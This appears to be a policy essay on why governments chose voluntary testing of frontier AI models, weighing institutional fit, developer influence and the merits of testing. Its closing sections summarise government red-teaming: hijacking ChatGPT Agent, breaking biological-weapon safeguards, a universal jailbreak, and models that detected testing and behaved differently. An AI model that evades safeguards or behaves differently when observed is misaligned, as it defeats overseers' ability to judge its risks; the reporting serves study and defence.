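In China, a company must test a public chatbot before launching it. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023, before the UK institute existed. They apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Models that a company uses only internally or for research are exempt.

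A technical document of February 2024 sets out the assessment. The company assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer, which prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

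Officials also test the models themselves rather than relying only on the company's results. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that local branches of the CAC were putting batches of questions to models from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. By the end of that year, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

Testing is central to the work of China's agency, which is powerful and did not get the idea from Britain. An agency may therefore test because it has legal powers, since an official who can keep a product off the market needs some grounds for deciding. In China the tests are part of something very like a licence, although the comparison of instruments treated licensing and testing as alternatives.

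The Chinese tests differ in purpose from the British ones, however. They assess whether a model's answers are acceptable, and many of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination and breaches of other people's rights. The UK institute mostly tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm. A defender of institutional fit could fairly say that China is not an example of a strong agency choosing the UK's kind of testing. But China does show that model testing in general does not depend on an agency being weak.

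### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Two American states with authority over developers used it differently. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use outside evaluators.

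Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation, but neither office tests models. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and made the law similar to California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect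 on 1 January 2027.

These laws fit the argument's prediction that governments with legal authority will use it and leave testing to others. But the two states also lacked the UK institute's large team of specialists in frontier models. An emergency office can receive incident reports with its existing staff, but it could not have run a month of hacking tests. California's lack of testers could therefore explain its choice just as well as its legal powers could. Another difficulty is that the legislature chose the approach for the agencies, as Sunak did in Britain when he settled on testing before the taskforce had hired its researchers.

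### Institutes without powers that did other work

Japan, Singapore, Canada, India and France all set up bodies with few or no powers over developers. If a lack of power were enough to lead an agency to test models, all five would have made testing their main work.

Japan's institute opened in February 2024 within an agency that promotes information technology. Araujo and his co-authors group it with the British and American institutes because evaluations were central to its plans. But it intended to draw on other institutes' evaluations and announced that it would not do research and development. It has mostly published guidance on testing. Its best-known early publications, from September 2024, were guides to evaluating AI safety and to red-teaming.

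Canada put research funding first. Its government promised C$50 million over five years for an institute, which opened in November 2024. Much of the institute's work consists of grants to academic researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and projects at the National Research Council. Its budget is roughly US$7 million a year, not far below the American institute's $10 million, so money alone is unlikely to explain why the American institute tests frontier models while the Canadian one mainly funds research.

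India announced its institute in January 2025 and designed it as a hub for universities and other partners, with projects on problems such as bias and deepfake detection. Araujo and his co-authors had observed that Indian discussions of AI gave much attention to health, education and agriculture. The government had earlier tried something close to licensing. In March 2024 it issued an advisory telling platforms to get permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models to the public. The advisory sounded binding, though its legal basis was doubtful. The government dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after an outcry from start-ups.

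France began by coordinating existing bodies through its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which was announced in January 2025 and is not a separate legal entity. These bodies include the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, and LNE, a laboratory that tests and certifies products. Their shared work is evaluation, as the institute's name suggests, so testing is classed here as central to INESIA. This classification is tentative because INESIA has published little.

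Singapore is the hardest to classify. Testing is central to its output, but mostly of a different sort from Britain's. It published a governance framework for AI in 2019, and in 2022 it released AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to test their own systems. The research centre that later became its safety institute was also founded in 2022, with about $37 million in funding. The institute has since led joint tests with other countries. Its recent guidance covers whole AI products, such as a customer-service assistant, rather than the underlying models, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

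Three of the five weak bodies therefore mainly did other work. The difference between them and the British and American institutes may be access to unreleased models. In 2024 Araujo and his co-authors thought Canada and the EU unlikely to do frontier evaluations except as partners of Britain and the United States, given their limited money, talent and access to the leading companies. Voluntary testing needs a developer's consent, and a small country has less to offer in exchange. A weak agency may well test unreleased models if it can get them, but otherwise it has to find other work, even if testing would suit it.

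### The four groups compared

| | Testing is central | Testing is not central |
|---|---|---|
| **Has legal powers** | China (CAC) | EU AI Office, so far; California; New York, from 2027 |
| **Has few or no legal powers** | UK; US; Singapore; France, tentatively | Japan; Canada; India |

The argument from fit predicts the bottom-left and top-right groups, which contain seven of the eleven cases. Testing is central for four of the seven weak bodies (57%) and one of the four strong ones (25%). This difference is in the predicted direction, but it would almost disappear if the AI Office started evaluating models in earnest next year, because the share among the strong bodies would rise to 50%.

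Chance could also produce a pattern like this. Suppose that legal powers had no bearing on testing, and that the five bodies for which testing is central were drawn at random from the eleven. At least four of the five would be weak bodies in 161 of the 462 possible draws, or about 35%. This is only a rough check, because governments don't make these choices at random and the table omits Australia, Kenya and South Korea, but it shows that such a small table can't support much of a conclusion.

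The exceptions are more informative. China counts against the claim that only a weak agency would make testing its main work, and Japan, Canada and India count against the claim that weakness leads to testing. The cases better fit a more modest claim, that a lack of powers makes testing more likely where an agency also has specialists and access to models, though the specialists and access explain much of why agencies test.

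### Copies of the British institute

All these percentages are calculated as if each government decided independently, but several did not. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor compared marriage customs across hundreds of societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of them had inherited or borrowed the same custom. If ten societies copied a custom from one neighbour, they count as one piece of evidence about why it arose.

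Countries clearly borrowed from each other in setting up AI agencies. Araujo and his co-authors credit Britain with the model and say the process leading to the Bletchley summit heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes. They also say Singapore repurposed an existing body along the same lines.

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. An organisation may conform because a government or a powerful partner requires it. It may imitate another that seems successful, especially when it doesn't understand the technology or is unsure of its own goals. Or its staff may belong to a profession whose members learn the same ideas of good practice and bring them to every employer. Under any of these pressures, a practice can spread even if it works no better than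 the alternatives.

Uncertainty was high in 2023 and 2024. Ministers who wanted to act on frontier AI could point to Britain, which had hosted a summit and set up an institute with well-known researchers, long before anyone could tell how much the institute's tests achieved. Outright compulsion probably mattered little, since no country had to set up an institute. Shared professional habits have become more important as evaluators in different countries adopt the same software and methods.

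The international network of institutes has strengthened those habits. At its launch in San Francisco in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions. Its four priorities were testing, research, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. A year later, at a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a new focus and announced that Britain would coordinate the group. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

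When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, it still had its original ten members, which did not include India. It had just completed its first guidance on best practice, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs. The Canadian institute wrote separately on what evaluators should disclose, and the French one on what they should test first when time and computing power are short. So even Canada, which began by funding research, now contributes to shared work on evaluation. The EU is also a member, even though it has legal powers.

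Imitation makes the agencies that later took up testing weak evidence for institutional fit, but it makes those that chose other work more interesting. Japan, Canada and India all had the British example in front of them and adopted the idea of an institute without making frontier testing its main work. Each turned instead to something its own institutions could readily do, whether drafting guidance, funding academics or coordinating universities. These choices show a kind of institutional fit, but one that depends more on an agency's resources than on its lack of legal powers.

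Singapore is the closest thing to a second, independent case of a government without binding AI rules turning to testing. It released its voluntary testing toolkit for companies a year before Britain announced a taskforce. But Singapore had an authority it could have used, and it chose a voluntary tool partly to encourage companies to adopt AI with confidence, a goal that suits industry as much as regulators.

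## The explanation from developer influence

Voluntary testing suited the AI companies as well as the agencies. Developers could still release a model whatever the testers found, and they faced lighter demands than they would have under a licence or a legal duty to report. People who attribute the rise of testing to developer influence doubt that it suited the companies by coincidence.

They argue that developers could influence governments through how they described the problem, without bribes or threats. By 2023 developers were describing the gravest danger of AI as a capability inside the model, such as skill at hacking or designing weapons, which a good enough test could reveal. They owned the models, had written many of the tests and employed many of the experts. Ministers who wanted to understand AI quickly therefore learned what the problem was and how to measure it from the companies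 or their former staff. Once governments had accepted that description, a testing body was the obvious response, and developers could welcome it because they kept control of their releases. A government that saw the main problem as discrimination by products already in use, or as a few companies' hold over data and computing, would have turned to inspectors or competition law.

*Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, makes a blunt version of this claim. AI Now, a research group critical of the industry, argues that concern about extreme risks brought governments closer to the technology companies, and that most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by industry. Its examples are the US institute's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and a partnership with Scale AI announced in February 2025. But Britain had settled on testing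 by May 2023, before any of these arrangements. The examples therefore show that companies and institutes worked closely together, but not how that work began.

### How an industry gets its way

The best-known theory of industry influence comes from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would use the state to keep out new rivals. America's Civil Aeronautics Board, for instance, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Stigler also compared American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s and found that they tended to be stricter where railway journeys were short and trucks competed hardest with trains. A retrospective in ProMarket praises the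 article but calls its most famous line an overclaim.

Stigler's theory explains voluntary testing poorly, because a test that a company may refuse keeps nobody out of the market. The later idea of "corrosive capture" fits better. Regulatory capture is the steering of policy towards an industry's interests and away from the public's. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call it corrosive when companies make regulation weaker or cheaper than the public interest requires. They think most recent complaints about capture concern this kind.

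Companies can influence officials by lobbying them, in public or in private. Exchange of staff, often called the revolving door, may also sway officials who used to work for a company or hope to join one. Officials may also depend on companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, which in AI are often dominant companies with an interest in the answer. Testing partly relieves this dependence, since an institute that has run its own tests need not rely on a developer's account of what a model can do.

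Cognitive capture is the hardest channel to detect, because it works through shared ideas, status and social ties, and the officials involved believe they are serving the public. The legal scholar James Kwak (2014) calls it "cultural capture" in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. He argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as similar to themselves, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle. In one experiment he cites, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also describes a bank executive who mistook someone at a meeting for a visitor from the new consumer protection bureau. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," and said they worked for the bank's own regulator.

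Anyone can tell such stories about an agency after the event, so Carpenter and Moss set a standard of proof. To claim capture, a critic should offer an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could refute. The critic should then show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry benefited or had a motive is not enough. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture. Kwak conceded the difficulty in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), where he wrote that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning that they have more than enough causes to explain them.

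A letter from 1892 shows why the standard is so strict. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the railways' regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it could protect the railways from harsher laws. The letter gives critics of voluntary AI testing a strong precedent, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it records what one man with a stake in the matter expected the commission to do and is not direct evidence of what it did.

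### Company advice and company promises

Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which solutions exist before the problems they are used to address, does not identify who had kept testing ready for ministers. A developer was involved as early as 2021, when Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher, and Jack Clark of the newly founded Anthropic published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. The paper proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do. In April 2023 Anthropic urged Congress to spend more on NIST's work measuring AI.

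The next month, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profits published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The paper argued that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide how to train and release them. Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano were co-authors and later worked for government institutes. In June Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred existing regulators, with NIST as their central adviser, to a new AI agency. The Biden administration placed its institute inside NIST five months later.

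These documents are fairly good evidence that companies asked for government measurement of AI, which governments provided. They are weaker evidence that companies intended to avoid binding rules, since a company can want better measurement for its own sake. NIST was also the natural agency to do this work, because measurement is its job and it had already published a framework for managing AI risks.

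On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, for risks that included hacking and biological weapons. They also promised to protect their models' weights, share information about risks, let outsiders report vulnerabilities and develop ways to label AI-generated content. The testing promise applied only to models more powerful than those already available. It included no minimum test length and no penalty for companies that broke the promise.

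Such promises could have persuaded officials that binding duties were unnecessary, but they cannot explain Britain's choice, because Sunak had secured access for British testers two months earlier. In the United States, the reporting duty that Biden imposed in October required more than the companies had offered. If the companies made their promises to avoid legal duties, they failed while that duty was in force.

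Developers' own safety frameworks had a clearer effect on official thinking. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into safety levels and sets out which test results should trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later issued frameworks built on a similar idea. In October 2023 the British government's paper on emerging safety processes prominently featured "responsible capability scaling", which closely resembled Anthropic's policy. Under such a framework, safeguards depend on test results, and the company decides which results count as dangerous.

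*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes evaluation frameworks as one of the industry's "mechanisms of legal influence", meaning that measures companies present as answers to safety concerns can also shape the law. Britain's paper is a plausible example, but it appeared after the government had chosen testing, so Anthropic's policy can have affected only how officials thought about the results.

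### Studies of the industry's influence

The most useful research on these channels is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. It reports 17 anonymous interviews from January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European and British policy experts. The researchers did not invite anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI and whether any were missing. Two people then coded the transcripts independently.

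| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Some remarks about agenda-setting come close to the claim about testing. An executive at an American think tank said that announcements such as Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House commitments in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. The British interviewee described workshops at which companies frame the question of which harms matter most, and worried that experts were turning a political issue into a technical discipline. That worry applies to testing, because people without technical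 training can seldom join an argument about how to score a model.

The study found less evidence of cognitive capture. The status of technology executives and engineers came up in seven interviews, and one interviewee thought elected officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". But none suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak says bank regulators did with banks. Most interviewees also did not believe American AI policy had been captured. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, so their worries are much closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's theory.

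The counts record how many interviews named a channel, not how much effect the channel had. The interviewer's table may have prompted some answers, and developers' staff had no chance to dispute them. The researchers also did not ask why the institutes had taken up testing. The study makes it likely that developers shaped what American policymakers talked about, but it does not show that this talk led to testing.

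Two newer studies have the same gap. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed a Senate subcommittee's six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that their accounts of AI made some forms of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. But some of the former insiders who testified at the last hearing had become prominent critics of the companies.

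In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The sample included 26 Reuters articles from the months around the Bletchley summit and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act. The most common justification for weak rules was that regulation stifles innovation, which was also the British government's reason for not legislating in 2023.

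The total of 249 should be read with caution, as Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how far capture had gone. Two people read each article, and before they conferred, they had labelled exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. They settled the differences by discussion. The results also depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection (about ten) but in only 3% of the 75 found by a systematic search of Reuters (about two). The low Reuters figure could mean that lobbying is rare, or that a news agency seldom sees it.

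### Staff who came from developers

Several of the people who built the institutes had worked for developers. Besides Leung, they included the UK institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US institute in April 2024, had been a researcher at OpenAI until 2021. People have also moved the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025 soon after leaving government. That October, Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic and said he would give his pay to charity.

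In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, von Knebel writes that governments need people who have worked close to the technology, but that secondments and similar exchanges raise worries about the revolving door between government and industry. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical staff in Congress sometimes make the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely. Such staff may be protecting the industry, or they may be noticing when a proposal would not work.

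Sunak and the companies agreed on testing five months before Leung arrived, which is evidence that staff exchange did not cause Britain's choice. Sunak's later jobs show that the companies valued him, but linking those jobs to his decisions as prime minister would require evidence that he was offered or expected such work in 2023.

Former developer staff could have had more influence over what the institutes tested and how they treated the companies, but their loyalties are uncertain. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, who tend to join because they want to protect the environment. Leung's stated reasons for leaving OpenAI sound more like those of the EPA staff. Her motives make favouritism less likely, but they don't rule out cognitive capture, because a person can dislike a former employer's power and still share its view of what the problem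 is.

### Evaluators outside the companies

People outside the AI companies also wanted governments to test models. ARC Evals, later called METR, had tested models before the UK taskforce existed, and it advised Anthropic on its scaling policy. Redwood Research and Apollo Research also grew out of a community of researchers who feared that advanced AI could escape human control. Many of these researchers wanted much stricter rules than the companies did. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for developers to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months, and for governments to impose a pause if developers refused.

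Most of their money also came from outside the developers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supported several of these groups. METR has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing. The groups are not fully separate from developers, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and the leading developers set up a fund in 2023 to pay for outside research on evaluations. Still, a non-profit that hopes to find evidence for a pause has a very different aim from a company trying to launch a product.

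If these groups did most to persuade governments, "developer influence" is the wrong name. Critics can answer with the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly supported the same bans because they sold illegal drink. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory to AI. It argues that sincere campaigners can influence how lawmakers see a new technology, and that industry lobbyists then shape the resulting rules to suit their own interests.

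R Street mainly worries about too much regulation, whereas critics of voluntary testing worry about too little, but its reasoning applies to both concerns. Safety researchers could have convinced ministers that dangerous capabilities were the problem, and companies could then have made sure the remedy was optional. Only the second step would count as developer influence, and there is less public evidence for it than for the first.

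### Developers who asked for licensing

On 16 May 2023, at the first of the six hearings that Leach studied, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked senators to create an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Microsoft published its own licensing proposal nine days later. The institutes never received licensing powers. At the hearing where Altman spoke, an IBM representative said that existing agencies could regulate AI, so the industry had no single position.

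Altman also asked for safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and for independent audits. His testimony supports the claim that developers defined the problem in terms of capabilities but, if sincere, contradicts the claim that they preferred tests to binding duties.

Stigler's theory would easily explain the call for licensing, because a licence can protect established companies from newcomers. Others doubt that this was the motive. An economist told Wei and colleagues that such barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, adds that technology firms have rarely lobbied for such protection in recent decades. Whatever Altman's reasons, two of the most influential companies in the field publicly asked for licensing, but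 neither Britain nor the United States introduced it.

Companies also resisted the testing they supposedly favoured. They refused to hand over model weights in 2023, and Google gave the UK institute one model only after releasing it. Developers would not have needed to refuse anything if they had completely controlled the policy.

Critics reply that a company can favour testing in principle while making sure it stays weak. Altman's later record supports their argument. AI Now notes that within fifteen months he went from calling regulation "essential" to opposing California's SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to document and review the safety of their most advanced models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Anthropic gave SB 1047 only hedged support, saying its benefits "likely outweigh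 its costs". Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

This reply risks making the claim impossible to disprove, because welcoming a test and refusing one would both count as signs of influence. A fairer version would predict that developers accept testing while it is short, private and without consequences, and oppose each change that would strengthen it. Much of the evidence fits this prediction. Some tests have lasted less than a week, and some in the industry objected to audits in the draft House bill of 2026. But OpenAI asked for more money for the US institute, and both OpenAI and Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside their offices. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the EU's code of practice, which provides for outside evaluation, while Meta refused. The prediction holds better for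 some companies than for others, and better for legal duties than for arrangements that a company can end.

### Whether influence and fit compete

The explanations from developer influence and institutional fit can both be true if they explain different decisions. Companies might have persuaded governments not to regulate, and the new agencies might then have turned to model testing because it suited agencies without legal powers.

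The evidence for influence over the first decision is uneven. The British white paper of 2023 said, as technology companies often do, that rigid rules could hold back innovation, but Conservative ministers had many reasons to believe this without the companies' help. The case is somewhat stronger after 2024, because Labour delayed the binding rules it had promised and the business secretary cited the risk of losing access to foreign models. But ministers could have worried about losing access without any company threatening to withhold a model. By the standard of Carpenter and Moss, a fear that ministers formed by themselves is not capture, which requires the industry to have acted.

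Their standard also requires a shift away from the public interest, and whether voluntary testing was such a shift depends on what it is compared with. It was better for the public than no outside examination, which was the usual position in 2022. A licensing system would have been better still, but no government had abandoned one to adopt voluntary testing. At most, the record so far would support what Carpenter and Moss call "weak capture", in which an industry's influence reduces the benefits of oversight without eliminating them.

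The two explanations are almost impossible to separate by looking only at the choice of testing. A policy tool suits an agency without powers if it needs no law, penalty or right of entry, and the same features make it easy for companies to accept. Almost any tool that suited the institutes would therefore have pleased the developers, whether or not they had asked for it.

The agencies' lack of legal powers may also have given developers much of their influence. An agency that needs a company's consent to test a model has to listen to the company about the terms, which gives the company influence it would not have over a regulator that could demand the model. That would explain why the signs of influence are clearer in the conditions of access than in the decision to test.

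The voluntary instruments that institutes neglected offer a better comparison. Both explanations are consistent with testing, but only influence predicts that agencies would avoid cheap alternatives that companies disliked. For example, DSIT proposed a channel for reporting harms in 2023, which could have embarrassed developers and never became nearly as prominent as testing. If officials neglected it because companies complained, influence would explain something that fit cannot. But they may equally have lacked time or expected poor reports.

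### Records that would show influence

Researchers have found this sort of evidence elsewhere. Birhane and colleagues cite documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group says the documents show how years of pressure from technology companies weakened safety duties in EU law. No comparable documents are public for the founding of the British or American institute. The most revealing records would show a proposal before and after companies saw it.

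| Record | What would support influence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the Downing Street meeting in May 2023 | Executives suggest testing as a substitute for legislation | Sunak arrives with the request and executives hesitate |
| Drafts of the White House commitments | Deadlines or penalties disappear after companies comment | The first draft, written by officials, already lacks them |
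| Papers on options for the UK taskforce | Officials drop a reporting channel after an objection from a developer | Officials drop it for lack of staff or useful evidence |
| Letters about the terms of access | Companies demand a say over publication and officials agree | Officials set the terms and companies accept them |
| Declarations of interest and job offers | An official negotiates a job while deciding on access | Officials with ties to a company take no part in decisions about it |

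Dated records showing an official draft with a binding duty, then a company's objection to that duty, then a later draft without it would be much more persuasive than any single record. Britain normally opens government records after 20 years, so papers from the spring of 2023 may stay closed until 2043 unless an inquiry or a freedom of information request leads to their release sooner.

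## The explanation from the merits of testing

Officials may have chosen testing because they judged it the best way to learn about dangers that neither governments nor companies understood. If so, the agencies' lack of legal powers and the companies' preferences made little difference to the choice.

The merits of testing explain the agencies' choice only if officials expected testing to be useful and chose it for that reason. People who favour this explanation can point to three years of results, but a discovery made in 2025 cannot have caused a decision made in 2023. It also matters what counts as useful, because a test can produce knowledge without changing what a developer does, and a developer can fix a fault that nobody would have exploited.

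### The scientific case in 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that training can give a model harmful abilities that its developer neither wanted nor predicted, so someone has to examine the model itself. The paper proposed dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, for example by hacking or helping to build a weapon, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it would tend to use such abilities harmfully. "Extreme" meant damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

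Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued the wrong goals. Testers could then raise an alarm without predicting who would misuse the model or how likely misuse was.

Shevlane and colleagues compared evaluation to the safety tests for food, drugs and airliners, whose results regulators can act on, and wanted something similar for AI. They advised policymakers to require outside audits of highly capable models and to write evaluations into the rules for releasing them. They considered evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

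Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, described three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and abilities spread quickly from one model to others. Testing mainly addresses the first. For the rest, the paper proposed safety standards, duties to register and report, and a way to enforce compliance, such as a supervisor with power to punish or a requirement for a licence to release a model. The standards to be enforced included evaluations and outside scrutiny.

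Seven people, including Jade Leung, worked on both papers. These researchers recommended evaluations and enforcement, but governments adopted the evaluations without the enforcement. The scientific case cannot explain that omission. It could explain why testing came first if, as DSIT suggested, studying the models was a first step towards regulating them. Shevlane and colleagues gave this approach some support by urging developers to educate policymakers, so that governments could write any rules that might eventually be needed.

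### What governments learned

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the best evidence that testing produces knowledge. It draws on two years of research on more than 30 models released between 2022 and October 2025. Testers usually ran each task ten times per model. In biology and chemistry, they also compared the models' scores with those of people who had PhDs or equivalent experience.

| Ability | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
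|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that would take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Eleven simplified tasks related to a model copying itself | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% for two models |
| Length of hacking task that a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the experts' score, 2022 | 60% above it |

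The experts answered only 38% of the biology questions correctly, so a score 60% higher is about 61%. The institute also measured uplift directly, by asking people without scientific training to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for example, slightly more than half of the other group would have.

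Some results were reassuring. In two randomised trials, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the web. An automated search of more than 2,700 transcripts from past tests found no stated intention to underperform in any model's reasoning, though a few models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

A single company could not easily have produced this picture, since it cannot test its rivals' unreleased models. But UK AISI did not name the models or their developers, so legislators could not tell whose safeguards were weakest. Knowledge that stays inside government reaches even fewer people. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration had not published the voluntary testing framework it completed in August.

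The US institute has been more open about Chinese models. In 2025 it compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 tests, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The DeepSeek models lagged on almost every measure, though according to the article the researchers considered their findings preliminary.

The institute's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 was more ambitious. NIST used 16 benchmarks from five fields to place 35 models on a common scale, on which each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. A model with an even chance at a task would have a 75% chance (odds of 3 to 1) if it scored 200 points higher and a 90% chance (9 to 1) if it scored 400 higher. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that the model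 trailed the best American models by about eight months.

Anyone can download DeepSeek V4, so the institute did not need the company's consent to test it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers another downloadable Chinese model, which came out on 6 November 2025 and which the institute tested the same month. Testing after release can evidently answer questions that matter to a government. These evaluations are weaker evidence of why officials value testing, because the president's AI Action Plan had directed the institute to examine Chinese models. Careful measurement can also bring good publicity. MeriTalk reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, praised the first DeepSeek study as a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI".

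### Fixes made after tests

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described changes they had made because of government tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that American testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but they then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI model itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

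British testers worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 they attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave them prototypes, the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and versions of the models with some restrictions removed. The two teams met roughly once a week until the products came out in July and August. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to enforcement and further training of its filters. By the end, getting past all the safeguards took sophisticated methods, and developing such an attack set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

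Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. After government testers found one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of attacks. Testers also had live access to the filters' scores, which showed them how close each attempt came to succeeding.

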